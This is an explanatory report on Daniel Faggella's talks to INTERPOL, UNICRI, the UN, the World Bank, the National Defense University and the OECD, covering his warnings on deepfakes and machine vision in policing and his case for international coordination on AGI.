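# Daniel Faggella's talks on AI for the UN, World Bank, INTERPOL and other bodies

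## Which international and government bodies has Faggella addressed, and in what role?

Daniel Faggella is an American entrepreneur who founded Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research and leads its research. Emerj is a market-research firm that studies which business uses of AI work and pay off, and sells the results to companies. He finished a master's degree in cognitive science at the University of Pennsylvania in 2012 and funded Emerj's early years by selling two previous businesses. He also argues publicly that nations need to agree on what kind of intelligence should follow humanity.

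*Daniel Faggella*, Emerj's biography of its founder, describes him as a regular speaker to business and government audiences, "with a focus on the critical near-term implications of artificial intelligence". Its examples include presentations for the World Bank, the United Nations and INTERPOL, alongside pharmaceutical and banking companies. The passage mentions only presentations, not an advisory role with the UN or any other organization. Further down the page, Emerj describes him as devoted to guiding technology and policy "that may well guide life beyond humanity", but this refers to his life's work and has no stated connection to the talks.

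Faggella's biography names three bodies, with which he had five engagements between July 2018 and July 2019. Emerj's event reports also list a visit to a US military university in the same period and a meeting in Paris five years later.

| Date | Place | Host | Event | Faggella's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2018 | Singapore | INTERPOL and UNICRI | First Global Meeting on the Opportunities and Risks of AI and Robotics for Law Enforcement | Invited speaker |
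| 16 August 2018 | Geneva | Conference on Disarmament, at the UN | Expert panel for delegates | Panellist |
| 10 and 24 September, 1 October 2018 | Romania, Thailand, South Africa | World Bank Group | Workshops on big data, AI and decision science in health and nutrition | Commissioned researcher, presenter and workshop facilitator |
| 24 October 2018 | Washington | National Defense University | Guest session with faculty and officers | Guest taking questions |
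| 2 April 2019 | UN headquarters, New York | UNICRI, INTERPOL and the UN missions of Georgia, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates | Artificial Intelligence and Robotics: Reshaping the Future of Crime, Terrorism and Security | Invited presenter of a demonstration |
| 2–4 July 2019 | Singapore | INTERPOL | INTERPOL World 2019 | Invited speaker |
| 12–13 November 2024 | Paris | OECD | Fall plenary of the Global Partnership on AI | Roundtable participant, from the OECD's expert group |

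The list may well be incomplete after 2019. It also relies heavily on Emerj, whose reports are short, mostly first-person notes on a site that advertises the firm. The notes contain details that can be checked (names, job titles, dates and time stamps), and they agree with the UN and INTERPOL documents on dates, places and main hosts wherever the two overlap. The errors are small. For instance, Emerj calls INTERPOL World annual, though it is held every two years, and describes the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit as more or less an arm of DARPA, the military research agency, though the two are separate organisations.

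### INTERPOL and UNICRI

Three of the engagements came out of a partnership between INTERPOL and the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI). INTERPOL is the intergovernmental police organisation, which had 194 member countries in 2019 and has an Innovation Centre in Singapore. UNICRI dates from 1968 and does research and training on crime prevention and justice. It opened a Centre for AI and Robotics in The Hague in 2017. Anita Hazenberg directed the INTERPOL centre and Irakli Beridze headed the UNICRI one. Together they hosted the first global meeting on AI and robotics in policing, in Singapore in July 2018.

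The UN-INTERPOL conference on AI had 47 attendees from 20 countries, including 25 from law-enforcement agencies and 14 from industry. According to Emerj's *Daniel Faggella Presented at a United Nations-INTERPOL Conference on AI*, Faggella spoke there on machine vision, software that recognises objects, faces or events in images and video. Hazenberg had arranged for him to speak.

This engagement has the firmest outside support of them all. UNICRI and INTERPOL's published account of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Law Enforcement* (2019), thanks Faggella and two other people by name for "their technical review of and contribution to this report". It also lists Emerj among the participants. However, Emerj is the only source for the title and slot of his talk. The report refers readers to an agenda that its annexes do not contain, and the hosts' news items on the meeting,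 UNICRI's *Tackling future policing challenges with AI and robotics* (2018) and a similar release from INTERPOL, quote only Hazenberg and Beridze. This seems a minor gap, since the hosts later trusted Faggella to review their report.

Faggella's review of the report, a primer for police leaders, was limited advisory work. Emerj says it helped flesh out the section on use cases with real examples, and credits the framework for sorting them to the report's authors and INTERPOL. The recommendations came from the participants' break-out sessions, and no document identifies any of them as his.

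Beridze invited him back for the event at UN headquarters in New York on 2 April 2019. According to Emerj, his task was to show what AI could do in generating content. The firm did this with a deepfake of UNICRI's director, Bettina Tucci Bartsiotas. A deepfake is a video altered with AI so that a real person appears to say something they never said. By Emerj's time stamps for the UN recording, the demonstration starts at 1:07:00 and Hazenberg's panel at 1:14:00, which leaves about seven minutes. This short demonstration to delegates was a presentation at the UN, as the biography says, and not advisory work.

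UNICRI's pages confirm that the event took place but not that Faggella took part. UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2019), the advance notice, gives the room and the hours and names the organisations supplying panellists, among them the New York Police Department, NATO's communications agency, Google and the predictive-policing company PredPol. Emerj is missing from that list and from UNICRI's *High-Level Event* (2019), the account published afterwards, which puts attendance at 150. The omission is weaker evidence against him than it seems, because Emerj never says he was on a panel. It says he showed the videos before the panels began and later put a question to the police department's deputy commissioner. Emerj's description of who sat on the panels also matches UNICRI's list. UNICRI had announced a live broadcast on the UN's web television service, so the recording would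 settle the question. Emerj tells readers which minute to check, which it would be unlikely to do if it had invented the appearance. Until someone checks the recording, his part in the event remains unconfirmed by the UN.

The New York talk led to the second Singapore talk. According to Emerj, Hazenberg saw the deepfake demonstration and asked Faggella to speak that July at INTERPOL World, the police organisation's large conference and trade fair. UNICRI and INTERPOL held their second joint meeting on AI in policing alongside it, and the two events are easy to confuse. Emerj places Faggella's talk at INTERPOL World and does not mention the joint meeting. UNICRI (2019) describes the joint meeting without naming him, as expected if he spoke only at the larger event. No known INTERPOL document names him as a speaker at INTERPOL World.

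### The Geneva panel

The Conference on Disarmament is the multilateral forum where states negotiate arms control. It meets at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva seat, and works by consensus, so any member can hold up a decision. Faggella reached the Conference through Wendell Wallach, a scholar of AI ethics and governance, who introduced him to Anja Kaspersen. She was the Conference's Deputy Secretary-General and directed the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office.

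Emerj says Faggella was invited because Kaspersen lacked someone from industry who could tell diplomats, most of them new to the subject, what AI could already do. That is believable, since three months earlier she had read out a speech for Møller, the head of the UN's Geneva office, that praised the involvement of industry, academia and civil society in these discussions (Møller, 2018, *Artificial Intelligence*). On the day, Faggella sat with technologists from the Red Cross, UN officials and specialists in autonomous weapons, and answered questions from national delegates.

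No known UN document names Faggella, so the type of session has to be inferred from other sources. In 2018 the Conference set up five subsidiary bodies to make progress on its agenda (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Subsidiary Body of the Conference on Disarmament discusses Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty*, 2018). The fifth covered new types of weapons of mass destruction, a comprehensive disarmament programme and transparency in armaments. Its coordinator, the Belarusian ambassador Yury Ambrazevich, later recalled that it had held expert sessions on subjects including the weaponisation of AI, according to UN Geneva's meeting summary (2019). One outside expert, Podvig, spoke to that body at the Palais des Nations on 23 August, a week after Faggella's panel (*New technologies and weapons of mass destruction*, 2018).

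The meeting dates are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. UN Geneva (2018) announced a public plenary for 14 August, and another of its summaries from that month ends with the date of the next plenary not yet set. A panel of outside experts on 16 August was therefore most probably a session of the fifth subsidiary body, though this is an inference.

If it is right, he briefed delegates in a body whose job was to discuss and report. The Conference adopted that body's report on 5 September. According to UN Geneva's summary, Indonesia's delegation said at the same meeting that none of the five reports was legally binding or started any negotiation. It is fair to say, as Emerj does, that he "spoke at the Conference on Disarmament", but not that he addressed arms-control negotiations.

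### The World Bank and the National Defense University

Of Faggella's engagements, his work for the World Bank, which lends to governments for development and trains their officials, can most accurately be called "advising". The Bank's Decision and Delivery Science Lead in Washington, whom Emerj does not name, had been on the firm's mailing list for two years when she needed research on what AI could do for low- and middle-income countries. Emerj took the commission and interviewed about 20 AI PhDs with healthcare backgrounds. Faggella then presented the findings at three regional workshops to officials working in health and government IT from Eastern Europe, Asia and Africa.

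He was hired to do research, and he recommended tools that those countries could realistically adopt. He also ran breakout groups in which each country's delegates worked through possible uses and the data they would need. This was consulting in the ordinary sense, though it concerned public health and had no bearing on AI governance.

The World Bank work is also among the least documented parts of the record. No known World Bank document confirms the commission or the workshops. A contract notice, a workshop programme or the interview study itself would be enough, and the official's job title is specific enough that someone could trace them. The OECD's web profile of Faggella repeats the World Bank, UN and INTERPOL claims, but it reads like a speaker's biography (it calls one of Emerj's products "the industry benchmark") and cannot count as independent confirmation.

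Emerj describes Faggella's session at the National Defense University, where the US military educates senior officers, as "rather free-form." Contacts at the Defense Innovation Unit had referred him to a professor who wanted AI in the curriculum. Emerj says he brought some points on what non-technical commanders should understand about AI, and the audience, mostly teaching staff but including an Air Force general, asked him about hiring and why large institutions find AI hard to adopt. Emerj publishes a photograph of him with the general. No confirmation from the university is known, though such an informal session might not have left much of a public record. Faggella's role was that of a guest teacher. Some of his answers may have been used in a syllabus, but by Emerj's own account the university did not commission anything from him.

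### The OECD expert group

Faggella's one formal advisory position is at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries that develops common economic policy. The OECD's undated profile, *Daniel Faggella*, lists him as a business representative in its Expert Group on AI Futures. Most of the talks lack such confirmation from the host organisation.

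The group studies where AI might go over the medium and long term and what governments could do about it. Its remit also includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, according to its concept note (OECD, 2023). The note lists Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German government as co-chairs. Members meet for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, usually by video. By mid-2024 they had listed 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options, according to notes from a meeting that summer (OECD, 2024). That November, OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) drew on this list and narrowed it to ten priority benefits and ten priority risks.

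This role is advisory, and the OECD sets out its limits in its terms of reference for experts. The groups are not official OECD bodies and issue no official guidance. Members work unpaid and do not represent the organisation. Faggella is one of seventy specialists in his group, according to the trade outlet PPC Land. Meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, and the OECD publishes its summaries without names. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of the 66 policy options, if any, he influenced.

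It is unclear when he joined. Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, an account of the Paris plenary, says he has been a member of the OECD's "AI Expert group" since 2018. The OECD did form its first AI expert group that year, but its list of participants, which covers members, other contributors and subgroup experts, does not include him. The futures group's parent network first met in early 2020. He may have had informal contact in 2018 that the list does not record, but no source other than Emerj supports 2018 as the date he became a member.

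It is also uncertain whether he is still a member. Terms last one year, and the co-chairs renew them partly on attendance, so an undated web profile is weak evidence of current membership. The group's future was on the agenda at that 2024 summer meeting, and in November the OECD was merging its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, a separate intergovernmental initiative. The last dated evidence of Faggella's participation is Emerj's report from Paris, which includes a photograph of him at a roundtable. It is safe to say that he was a member in November 2024.

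## What did he tell these audiences about AI?

Faggella mostly gave health ministries, diplomats and military teachers the same advice that Emerj sells to companies, about what AI can do now, what it needs and where it is worth using. In his talks to police and security officials, he moved on to faked images and video, and eventually to who would control the online world. Emerj's reports give his topics and some conclusions, but for the Geneva panel and the National Defense University they record more of the questions than of his answers.

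### AI as a tool for governments

The World Bank research aimed to identify AI tools that a low- or middle-income country could adopt now and get some value from. The roughly 20 AI PhDs whom Emerj interviewed pointed to tools with very low integration costs, which a hospital or ministry could connect to its existing systems cheaply. Faggella passed this on and, according to Emerj, told officials which technologies might be out of reach for now because of the data infrastructure and talent they required.

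Emerj does not apply the test to a specific tool, but two of its observations suggest an example. In South Africa, keeping patients on HIV treatment was a top priority. In Kenya and Zimbabwe, many medical stations kept their records on paper, and Faggella thought it made no sense to offer them experimental AI. Suppose a ministry whose clinics use paper records wants software to predict which patients will stop HIV treatment, so that nurses can reach them before they do.

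Data is the first obstacle. Kwarah, da-Costa Vroom and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating predictive performance, validity, and applicability of machine learning models*, reviewed 12 models built for this purpose. The models learn from old records which patients went on to miss an appointment by at least 28 days. They used an average of 15 pieces of information, and the median sample size was about 136,000. The ministry would have to type up all of that before it could train a model. Borrowing another country's model would not solve this, because the software needs each new patient's details to produce a score, and developers had tested only two of the 12 models on outside data.

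Integration and talent come next. A risk score is useless unless it reaches the nurse in time, which requires a computer, power and usually a connection at the clinic. Someone also has to notice when the predictions are wrong. By Faggella's test, the ministry should digitise its appointment registers first. A text-message reminder would pass the test much sooner because it needs only a phone number and a date.

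Even with good records, the ministry would have to decide what result it wanted. The average model in the review had an AUC of 0.668, which means that, given one patient who stopped treatment and one who did not, it would rate the one who stopped as riskier about two times in three, compared with one in two for guessing. With the error rates of one large South African model, 1,000 predictions, 119 of them for patients who do stop, would produce about 383 flags. Of these, 72 would be correct, and the model would miss the other 47 cases. Following up about five patients for each one who would stop may be worthwhile by phone, but probably not by home visit.

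Later work supports putting the records first. A 2026 review, *Machine Learning in HIV Care and Antiretroviral Therapy*, reports that treatment interruptions in Nigeria fell from 58.6% to 14.2% after a prediction model was added to the national electronic records system. A before-and-after figure cannot show how much of the drop the model caused, and a drop that large probably had other causes too. In *Applying Machine Learning to Predict Loss to Follow-Up*, Wu, Shaw and colleagues (2026) trained similar models on the records of 115,822 patients at 167 facilities in Haiti. This shows that a very poor country can build the necessary database. Putting the predictions to use is slower. In South Africa, *Triaging Clients at Risk of Disengagement from HIV Care* (2025) still refers to a "limited number of implemented tools".

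Eight years later, the World Bank (2026) gave similar advice in its *World Development Report*. It recommended adopting small, low-cost tools, adapting them to local conditions, and investing first in power, connectivity and skills. The Bank was more optimistic about what such tools can already do, and there is no sign that Emerj's work influenced its report.

Faggella had less to offer on how to build the data infrastructure. None of the interviewees had a step-by-step plan, and he told readers that no country had mastered the problem. The interviewees suggested privacy rules that still let researchers use the data, and systems open enough to work with new tools. They also recommended going to events to meet people from profitable healthcare systems that already used AI, but that advice is little help to a ministry whose clinics work on paper.

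The Geneva panel was more basic. Delegates asked Faggella what AI could do at the time, why AI specialists were hard to keep, and how armed forces might use the technology, for example in machine vision. Emerj reports no position from him on autonomous weapons. He came away thinking that policymakers knew far less about AI than executives in banking or pharmaceuticals, and he attributed the gap to competition. Banks could see what machine learning was doing for their rivals, while diplomats had not yet felt any direct effect.

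According to Emerj, senior officers at the National Defense University asked the same questions as Faggella's usual clientele of executives: what is possible, what is working, and where can I apply it? He gave them a framework for recognising problems that suit AI without technical knowledge, so that they could deal with defence contractors, though Emerj does not describe it. One Army participant was interested in tanks and Humvees. Others wanted to know how American capabilities and talent compared with those of China, Israel and the EU, and Faggella regretted not saying more about China.

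Faggella presented Emerj's business method to officials almost unchanged. The World Bank breakout groups followed it step by step, from a possible use of AI to the data it would need and the result to aim for. The method suits a health ministry or an army, since each is a customer with a goal, but it is less useful to a disarmament forum, where states have to decide what to restrict. Police forces are customers too. When Faggella asked John Miller of the New York Police Department in April 2019 how the private sector would contribute, Miller answered that vendors would develop the technology and that police needed enough talent to vet and buy it.

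### Detecting images and creating them

In his first talk in Singapore, in July 2018, Faggella looked two to four years ahead at software that detects things in images and software that creates images.

For detection, Faggella suggested that police could use machine vision to find faces and anomalies in security footage, and could borrow methods from shops and factories. Engineers train a network on large numbers of labelled pictures until it can pick out a face, a vehicle or an event in footage it has not seen before. To identify someone, the software converts the face into a list of numbers and searches a database for close matches. To find an anomaly, it learns what a scene normally looks like and flags departures from that. Surveillance cameras became widely available in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the *Visual Processing* section of the hosts' report on the meeting. Machine vision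 appeals to police because no force has the staff to watch everything the cameras record.

His warnings were about generated images and video. According to Emerj, he told the meeting that police could use them to falsify evidence and criminals could use them to make footage of events that never happened. For example, a fabricated security clip could place an innocent person at the scene of a crime or give a guilty one an alibi. He was fairly blunt in naming police as possible forgers, since they made up most of his audience.

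Emerj's short report on the talk doesn't cover false matches or bias in detection, the usual objections to facial recognition in policing. Delegates raised bias in New York the following year. One pointed out that few police officers were women, so algorithms might take on a male perspective, and there were questions about race in crime prediction. In 2018, Faggella thought that teaching national police forces how the technology worked would do more good than harm.

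### The deepfake demonstration

At UN headquarters in April 2019, Emerj showed delegates a deepfake of Bettina Tucci Bartsiotas, then UNICRI's acting director. The team started with a one-minute video of her talking about deepfakes and edited her voice to say "pineapple pizza" in place of some of her words. It also put her face on a model's head, so that she appeared to say what the model was saying. The clip ran after the formal opening statements and, Emerj reports, got some good laughs. A second video then covered the consequences for law enforcement.

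Emerj says only that it used open-source technology. The usual open-source method at the time relied on autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an image into a short code and then rebuild it. A shared encoder learned to compress pictures of both people into codes that captured features such as pose, expression and lighting. A separate decoder for each person learned to rebuild that person's face. To make the swap, the operator fed a frame of the model into the encoder and passed the code to the decoder trained on Bartsiotas. The decoder produced her face with the model's expression, and the software blended it into the original frame.

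This method needs plenty of footage. A minute of video at 25 frames a second gives 1,500 pictures, but most of them are nearly identical, so the decoder sees few angles and expressions. In *Beyond Deepfakes* (Emerj, 2019), an essay written after the event, Faggella mentions the single minute of data, the tight schedule and the very small budget, and judges that the video came out "reasonably well all things considered". These limits arguably made the demonstration more useful, because they showed that a small firm could make such a video with free software. The words were deliberately absurd, so the demonstration did not test whether the video would fool anyone.

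Faggella had also wanted to talk about government control of the virtual world and about AI newscasters used for propaganda in China. Someone he does not name asked him to remove those remarks, so the delegates in New York seem not to have heard the most political part of his argument.

*Beyond Deepfakes* listed dancing bodies, 3D cities, paintings and music alongside faked faces, and Faggella argued that all of these were part of one change. For five or six generations, he wrote, images, audio and video had been "artifacts of events that actually happened", and soon they would not be. He saw benefits in this, such as history lessons with a virtual George Washington.

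The essay names three near-term threats. The first is an imbalance between open and closed countries. A state that filters its own internet can send fakes into a democracy while staying hard to manipulate itself. Factions inside a democracy can also use fakes against each other. The second is that one-party states could use generated news and online monitoring to shape their citizens' loyalties. Third, Faggella feared that persistent fakery would destroy trust in the media and push open societies to close themselves off, with each country relying on its own information system and suspecting everyone else's.

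His argument about democracies is plausible but incomplete, because he gives little weight to the ways an open society can detect fakes, such as a free press and independent researchers. He also predicts in the essay that within 20 to 30 years people will spend far more of their time in generated worlds. Nothing in Emerj's account of the New York event suggests he told delegates this.

### Generated content and power

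Three months later, at INTERPOL World, Faggella returned to the theme of state control in a talk titled "AI, Programmatically Generated Content, and Power". He began with current deepfakes and audio and video that can be faked. He then turned to competition between countries and big technology companies, and said that countries might seek to own the experience within their digital ecosystems. According to Emerj, he said their motives would be to prevent challenges to their power and to improve security.

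The summary contains little more than this, but the reasoning is easy to follow. If people get their news, entertainment and much of their company through software, whoever runs the software influences what they believe. A government that leaves this to a foreign platform is exposed to the platform's owners and to anyone who can plant fakes on it. It could respond by blocking the platform, promoting a domestic one or controlling what either may generate. These steps would protect both citizens from foreign fakes and the government from its critics, which is presumably why Faggella discussed security and power together.

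He later took the idea much further in Emerj's *Substrate Monopoly*, from about 2023, where he argues that the world's most powerful nations and organisations will spend the rest of the century competing for the computers that house human experience and AI. No source reports him making so strong a claim in the 2019 talk.

### Which warnings have held up

His warning about criminals has held up best. In July 2025 Thaier Hayajneh, who directs Fordham University's cybersecurity centre, told a conference about an employee who had paid fraudsters $25 million after a video call with deepfake versions of the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Fordham Now, the university's news site, also gives an estimate of more than $200 million in losses worldwide in the first quarter of 2025. That figure is only a rough guide because it comes from Resemble AI, a voice-technology company with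 a commercial interest in the subject. In 2018 Faggella had described a somewhat different crime, in which criminals forge a record of an event rather than impersonate people to get money. His New York demonstration was closer to the fraud Hayajneh described.

Others shared this worry by 2019. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Deep Fakes* (2019), Vinh Nguyen of the US National Security Agency said that the Senate intelligence committee had already asked his team about the threat, largely because of the coming presidential election.

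Faggella's warning about police was less common, and a serious case now supports it. In June 2026 Derbyshire police in England opened a criminal investigation into one of their own officers, who allegedly used AI to create evidential material in several cases. According to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026), the force had taken the officer off frontline duties but had made no arrests. The OECD incident database entry *Police Officer Investigated for AI-Fabricated Evidence in Criminal Cases* (2026) describes it as the first known UK case of its kind, though AI wrote that summary. The allegation is unproven, and the force has not said whether the material was video, images or text. If it is true, Faggella was right about the danger but expected it too soon, since the two to four years he predicted ended in 2022.

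Other police forces have had milder trouble with images. *Vancouver Police Just Swapped Their AI-Edited Drug Bust Photos For New Ones* (Saleem, 2026) reports that people remained sceptical after Vancouver police replaced AI-edited photographs of a drug bust in June 2026. In New Zealand, police admitted using AI on a picture they had posted to Facebook, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Cops admit using AI on pic posted to their Facebook*. Neither report is about forged evidence. The Vancouver reaction fits Faggella's fear that people would stop trusting what they see, but it is far milder than a society closing itself off.

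Faggella seems to have overlooked AI-generated text. Emerj's accounts of his security talks mention only images, audio and video, and the catalogue in *Beyond Deepfakes* has no entry for text, although OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable news stories, in February 2019. Text may prove the larger problem for the police, because officers write reports every day and have a legitimate reason to want help with them. In November 2026, prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, warned police agencies about the use of AI in report narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

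His forecast about machine vision was sound but modest. In 2018 he found that AI was not yet a regular part of policing in any country. By June 2026 the UK was launching PoliceAI, a national centre for AI in policing, as Henrys noted in *Police officer being investigated 'for using AI to create evidential material'*. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union describes a new generation of vision software that uses the same architecture as language models and can interpret both pictures and ordinary language. Operators can therefore ask about footage in words, whereas older systems mostly detected categories their engineers had chosen in advance.

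Some of his dates for image generation were too optimistic. In 2019 he expected generated video of people dancing to be almost indistinguishable from real footage within two years. Six years later, Hayajneh's co-presenter Maria Chano told the Fordham audience that out-of-sync lips or odd eye movements still sometimes revealed a deepfake, but that the fakes were becoming more sophisticated.

The forecast that states would try to own their digital ecosystems is harder to judge. China fits it well, with a detailed strategy for immersive online worlds that is meant to strengthen its technological sovereignty and the Communist Party's power. But the forecast is a poor match for the United States. *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, a 2025 law review article, cites the "much-remarked inability" of states to govern giant platforms with the usual tools of economic regulation, and argues that American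 technology oligarchs are reshaping public institutions to suit themselves. Faggella's later essay, *Substrate Monopoly*, allows for both outcomes. He writes that companies such as Apple, Google and Meta have the strongest bargaining position because they control how people reach the internet, but that governments still control armed force.

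## How do the talks relate to his case for international coordination on AGI?

Faggella distinguished his talks from his case for international coordination on AGI. He made the long-term case in his essay *The International Governance of AI*, subtitled "We Unite or We Fight". There he wrote that whatever the UN or INTERPOL asked him to speak about concerned "the near-term security implications of AI", such as deepfakes, cybersecurity, policing and defence. He hoped that within a year or two he could encourage that conversation to shift towards brain-machine interfaces, strong AI (his older term for AGI) and the future of the human condition.

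It is undated, but its contents give some clues to when Faggella wrote it. He mentions Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which the companies announced in late July 2019, about three weeks after INTERPOL World, so he wrote it after all his known talks to the UN and INTERPOL. He writes of power struggles over "the next forty years" and expects very powerful AI by 2060 at the latest, which suggests a date around 2020. But he also refers to *Substrate Monopoly* as an essay he had already written, and that one seems to date from about 2023. Emerj may have revised either of them since.

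Whichever date is right, he is not known to have raised AGI in any later talk to the UN or INTERPOL. His OECD expert group covered AGI, but its confidentiality rule keeps who said what private. He took the subject to other audiences instead. Koetsier's *After AGI with Dan Faggella* describes him as a speaker at the Beneficial AGI conference in Panama, which was not a government body.

### The argument of "We Unite or We Fight"

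Faggella starts from psychological egoism, the theory that people always act in their own interest. He thinks nations do the same, so an arms race is the default whenever a new technology offers power. With AGI, the prize might be the last human empire, and a war over it, fought with autonomous, biological and nuclear weapons, could kill everyone. He also argues that humanity cannot stay as it is, because every species dies off or evolves into something else, and people can slow technology but not stop it. In his view, the remaining option is to choose a direction together.

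Faggella's case for coordination has the prisoner's dilemma at its core. Suppose two states can each race to build AGI or hold back. Each would most like to race alone and would least like to hold back alone, but both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. If neither can see what the other is doing, each does better by racing, so they end up in the race both wanted to avoid. The same self-interest can sustain restraint if each state can see the other's projects in time to respond. Each can then hold back for as long as the other does, and neither gains by cheating. Faggella doesn't spell this out, but something like it has to be true if selfish states are ever to cooperate.

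His point about species is weaker than it looks because it gives no reason to act this century. The urgency comes entirely from his forecast that superpowerful AI and human cognitive enhancement will become viable between 2040 and 2060.

Security scholars disagree about the AGI arms race. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already leading to corner-cutting and could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or violent conflict. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that most of the danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, so reaching AGI sooner could make the world more stable. James Fearon contends that nuclear powers could still destroy each other even with AGI. If he is right, the winner would not get the "unassailable relative power" that Faggella expects,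 and there would be less reason to race.

Faggella wants a global body with two functions, steering and transparency. Steering means keeping a "living map" of the good and bad futures humanity might move towards, with support from the public and national leaders. Transparency means setting standards for the lawful development of AI and brain technology, and detecting stockpiling, aggression and reckless projects. He expects this to be far more complex than nuclear non-proliferation.

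Steering would work backwards from the distant future. Nations would agree on ultimate goals and values, then judge scenarios 100 to 200 years ahead, then those 20 to 60 years ahead, and finally work out what policies are needed now and who should do what. For example, if nations decided that a permanent split between ordinary humans and those with intelligence-raising brain implants would be bad, they might restrict the implants until most people could have them. Inspectors would then look for laboratories that broke the restriction.

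Rival states could inspect each other's AI projects simply because they all fear a war or an accident. They wouldn't need a shared view of what should come after humanity, which would be much harder to reach. Faggella ties the two together, which makes inspection harder to agree on than it has to be.

### Goals modelled on the UN's

In Emerj's *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, also undated, Faggella borrows the format of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 aims that member states adopted in 2015 for the period to 2030, including ending poverty and hunger. The goals are not legally binding, but they give governments and charities a common list to work from. Faggella thinks people can agree on them because they mostly concern relieving suffering. They don't address where humanity is heading afterwards, and he asks whether a planet of slightly happier humans and animals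 is the highest goal anyone can imagine for a hundred years from now.

He proposes two long-term goals to fill the gap. One is a set of "North Star" goals, for which nations would sort possible futures into "probably beneficial" and "probably detrimental". His examples include people spending most of their lives in virtual reality, a conscious superintelligence spreading across the galaxy, and a world that bans brain augmentation and limits AI so that present-day humans stay in charge. The other is global transparency and steering, which he says would reduce the risk of war and save countries from repeating each other's experiments.

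The resemblance to the SDGs is mostly in form. Officials can count the people living below a poverty line, but it is hard to see what they would count to measure progress towards a probably beneficial posthuman future.

Faggella adds that he uses the SDGs because they are familiar, and that the UN doesn't have to be the body that achieves his goals. His appearances at the UN are therefore not evidence that he wants it to govern AGI.

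Faggella's preferred outcome is what he calls the worthy successor. A WIRED article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society describes this as an AI so capable and wise that people would willingly let it decide, in humanity's place, how life develops from then on. The posthuman transition is the change from leadership by present-day humans to leadership by such an AI, or by radically enhanced humans. Coordination matters to this idea because an arms race would select for whichever AI wins, whether or not it is worthy. But someone who wants humans to stay in charge has the same reason to fear an arms race, and can accept the case for coordination while rejecting the successor.

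### What connects the talks to the case

By his own account, Faggella was making the case for international coordination on AGI before he gave these talks. He says he has made it since 2013, dates his first TEDx talk to 2014 and mentions articles from years before that. He also says the theme compelled him to found Emerj. His first known talk to an international body came four years after the TEDx talk. The talks could still have given him evidence, contacts, credentials or a chance to develop his thinking about power.

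The talks add little evidence for his case. After the New York event, Emerj reported "a lot of vague calls for international governance" and a common feeling among nations that some of these technologies would need it, with an occasional hint that the UN should be in charge. But the event was about crime, terrorism and security, so these calls are almost no evidence of support for governing AGI. In Geneva, Emerj found delegates curious, sceptical and poorly informed about AI. This is more relevant, since Faggella wants world leaders to understand the posthuman transition, but if anything it shows how hard his project is. He cites neither observation in the two essays.

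At least one relationship from Faggella's security talks carried over into his long-term discussion of AGI. Irakli Beridze of UNICRI, who invited him to UN headquarters in 2019, later appeared as a guest on The Trajectory, Faggella's podcast about AGI and the posthuman transition, in the episode *Can the UN Help with Global AGI Governance?*. Beridze's appearance does not mean that UNICRI supports Faggella's proposals.

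Faggella also uses the talks as a credential, though fairly openly. "We Unite or We Fight" includes a photograph of him speaking at the UN in Geneva, which lends some authority to an argument he is not known to have made there. The caption says he was speaking about defence, and the sentence below it says his UN and INTERPOL talks concern near-term security. Emerj has been less restrained about his later role as a respondent to a book by the Millennium Project, a futures-research organisation. The firm's *The Business Implications of Global AGI Regulation and Oversight* says this contribution places Emerj "directly within the global governance dialogue".

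That article also advises chief executives to help write the rules for AGI and to use safety audits to build "regulatory moats", or barriers against competitors. In his SDG essay, Faggella had predicted that powerful companies would embrace governance early to gain a political and public-relations advantage. Emerj now gives its readers similar advice. This doesn't weaken his argument, but the firm has a commercial interest in the subject.

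The closest connection is the theme of power. At INTERPOL World in 2019, Faggella described a rivalry over digital ecosystems. "We Unite or We Fight" returns to that rivalry on a larger scale, as a contest for control over the future of intelligence. Emerj's summary of the 2019 talk describes the rivalry but not his proposed remedy, and it mentions no global body, steering or inspections.

### The AGI Governance interviews

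Faggella has continued the argument in a Trajectory series called AGI Governance. Its third episode, *The Beginning of AGI Global Coordination*, came out on 13 December 2024. The guest was Stephen Ibaraki, founder of AI for Good, an initiative of the UN's telecommunications agency. The episode notes list "The International Governance of AI" among its references, so the essay was still part of Faggella's case then.

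Faggella's SDG essay imagines a unified council of nations, but some of his guests favor quite different arrangements. In The Trajectory's *A Multi-Pronged Approach to Pre-AGI Coordination*, Xue Lan, a Chinese scholar of public policy, argues that governance has to evolve as an adaptive network. The UN can set frameworks among nations, while companies, safety institutes and industry associations do other parts of the work. Xue's network seems more achievable, since the other groups can keep working when diplomacy stalls, but it has no obvious forum for humanity to decide what should succeed it.

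Xue also belongs to an expert panel of the council of former UN General Assembly presidents. According to The Millennium Project's *AGI governance* (2025), the panel wants a General Assembly meeting on AGI and a global observatory to track progress and give early warnings. The observatory would provide part of what Faggella means by transparency.

Faggella's SDG essay cites chemical-weapons agreements as a limited model for monitoring between nations. In his interview, Beridze points out that chemical weapons were narrow, outdated and ultimately unwanted, whereas advanced AI is general-purpose and everyone wants it. Agreements to give up unwanted weapons are therefore a poor guide to sharing control of AI.

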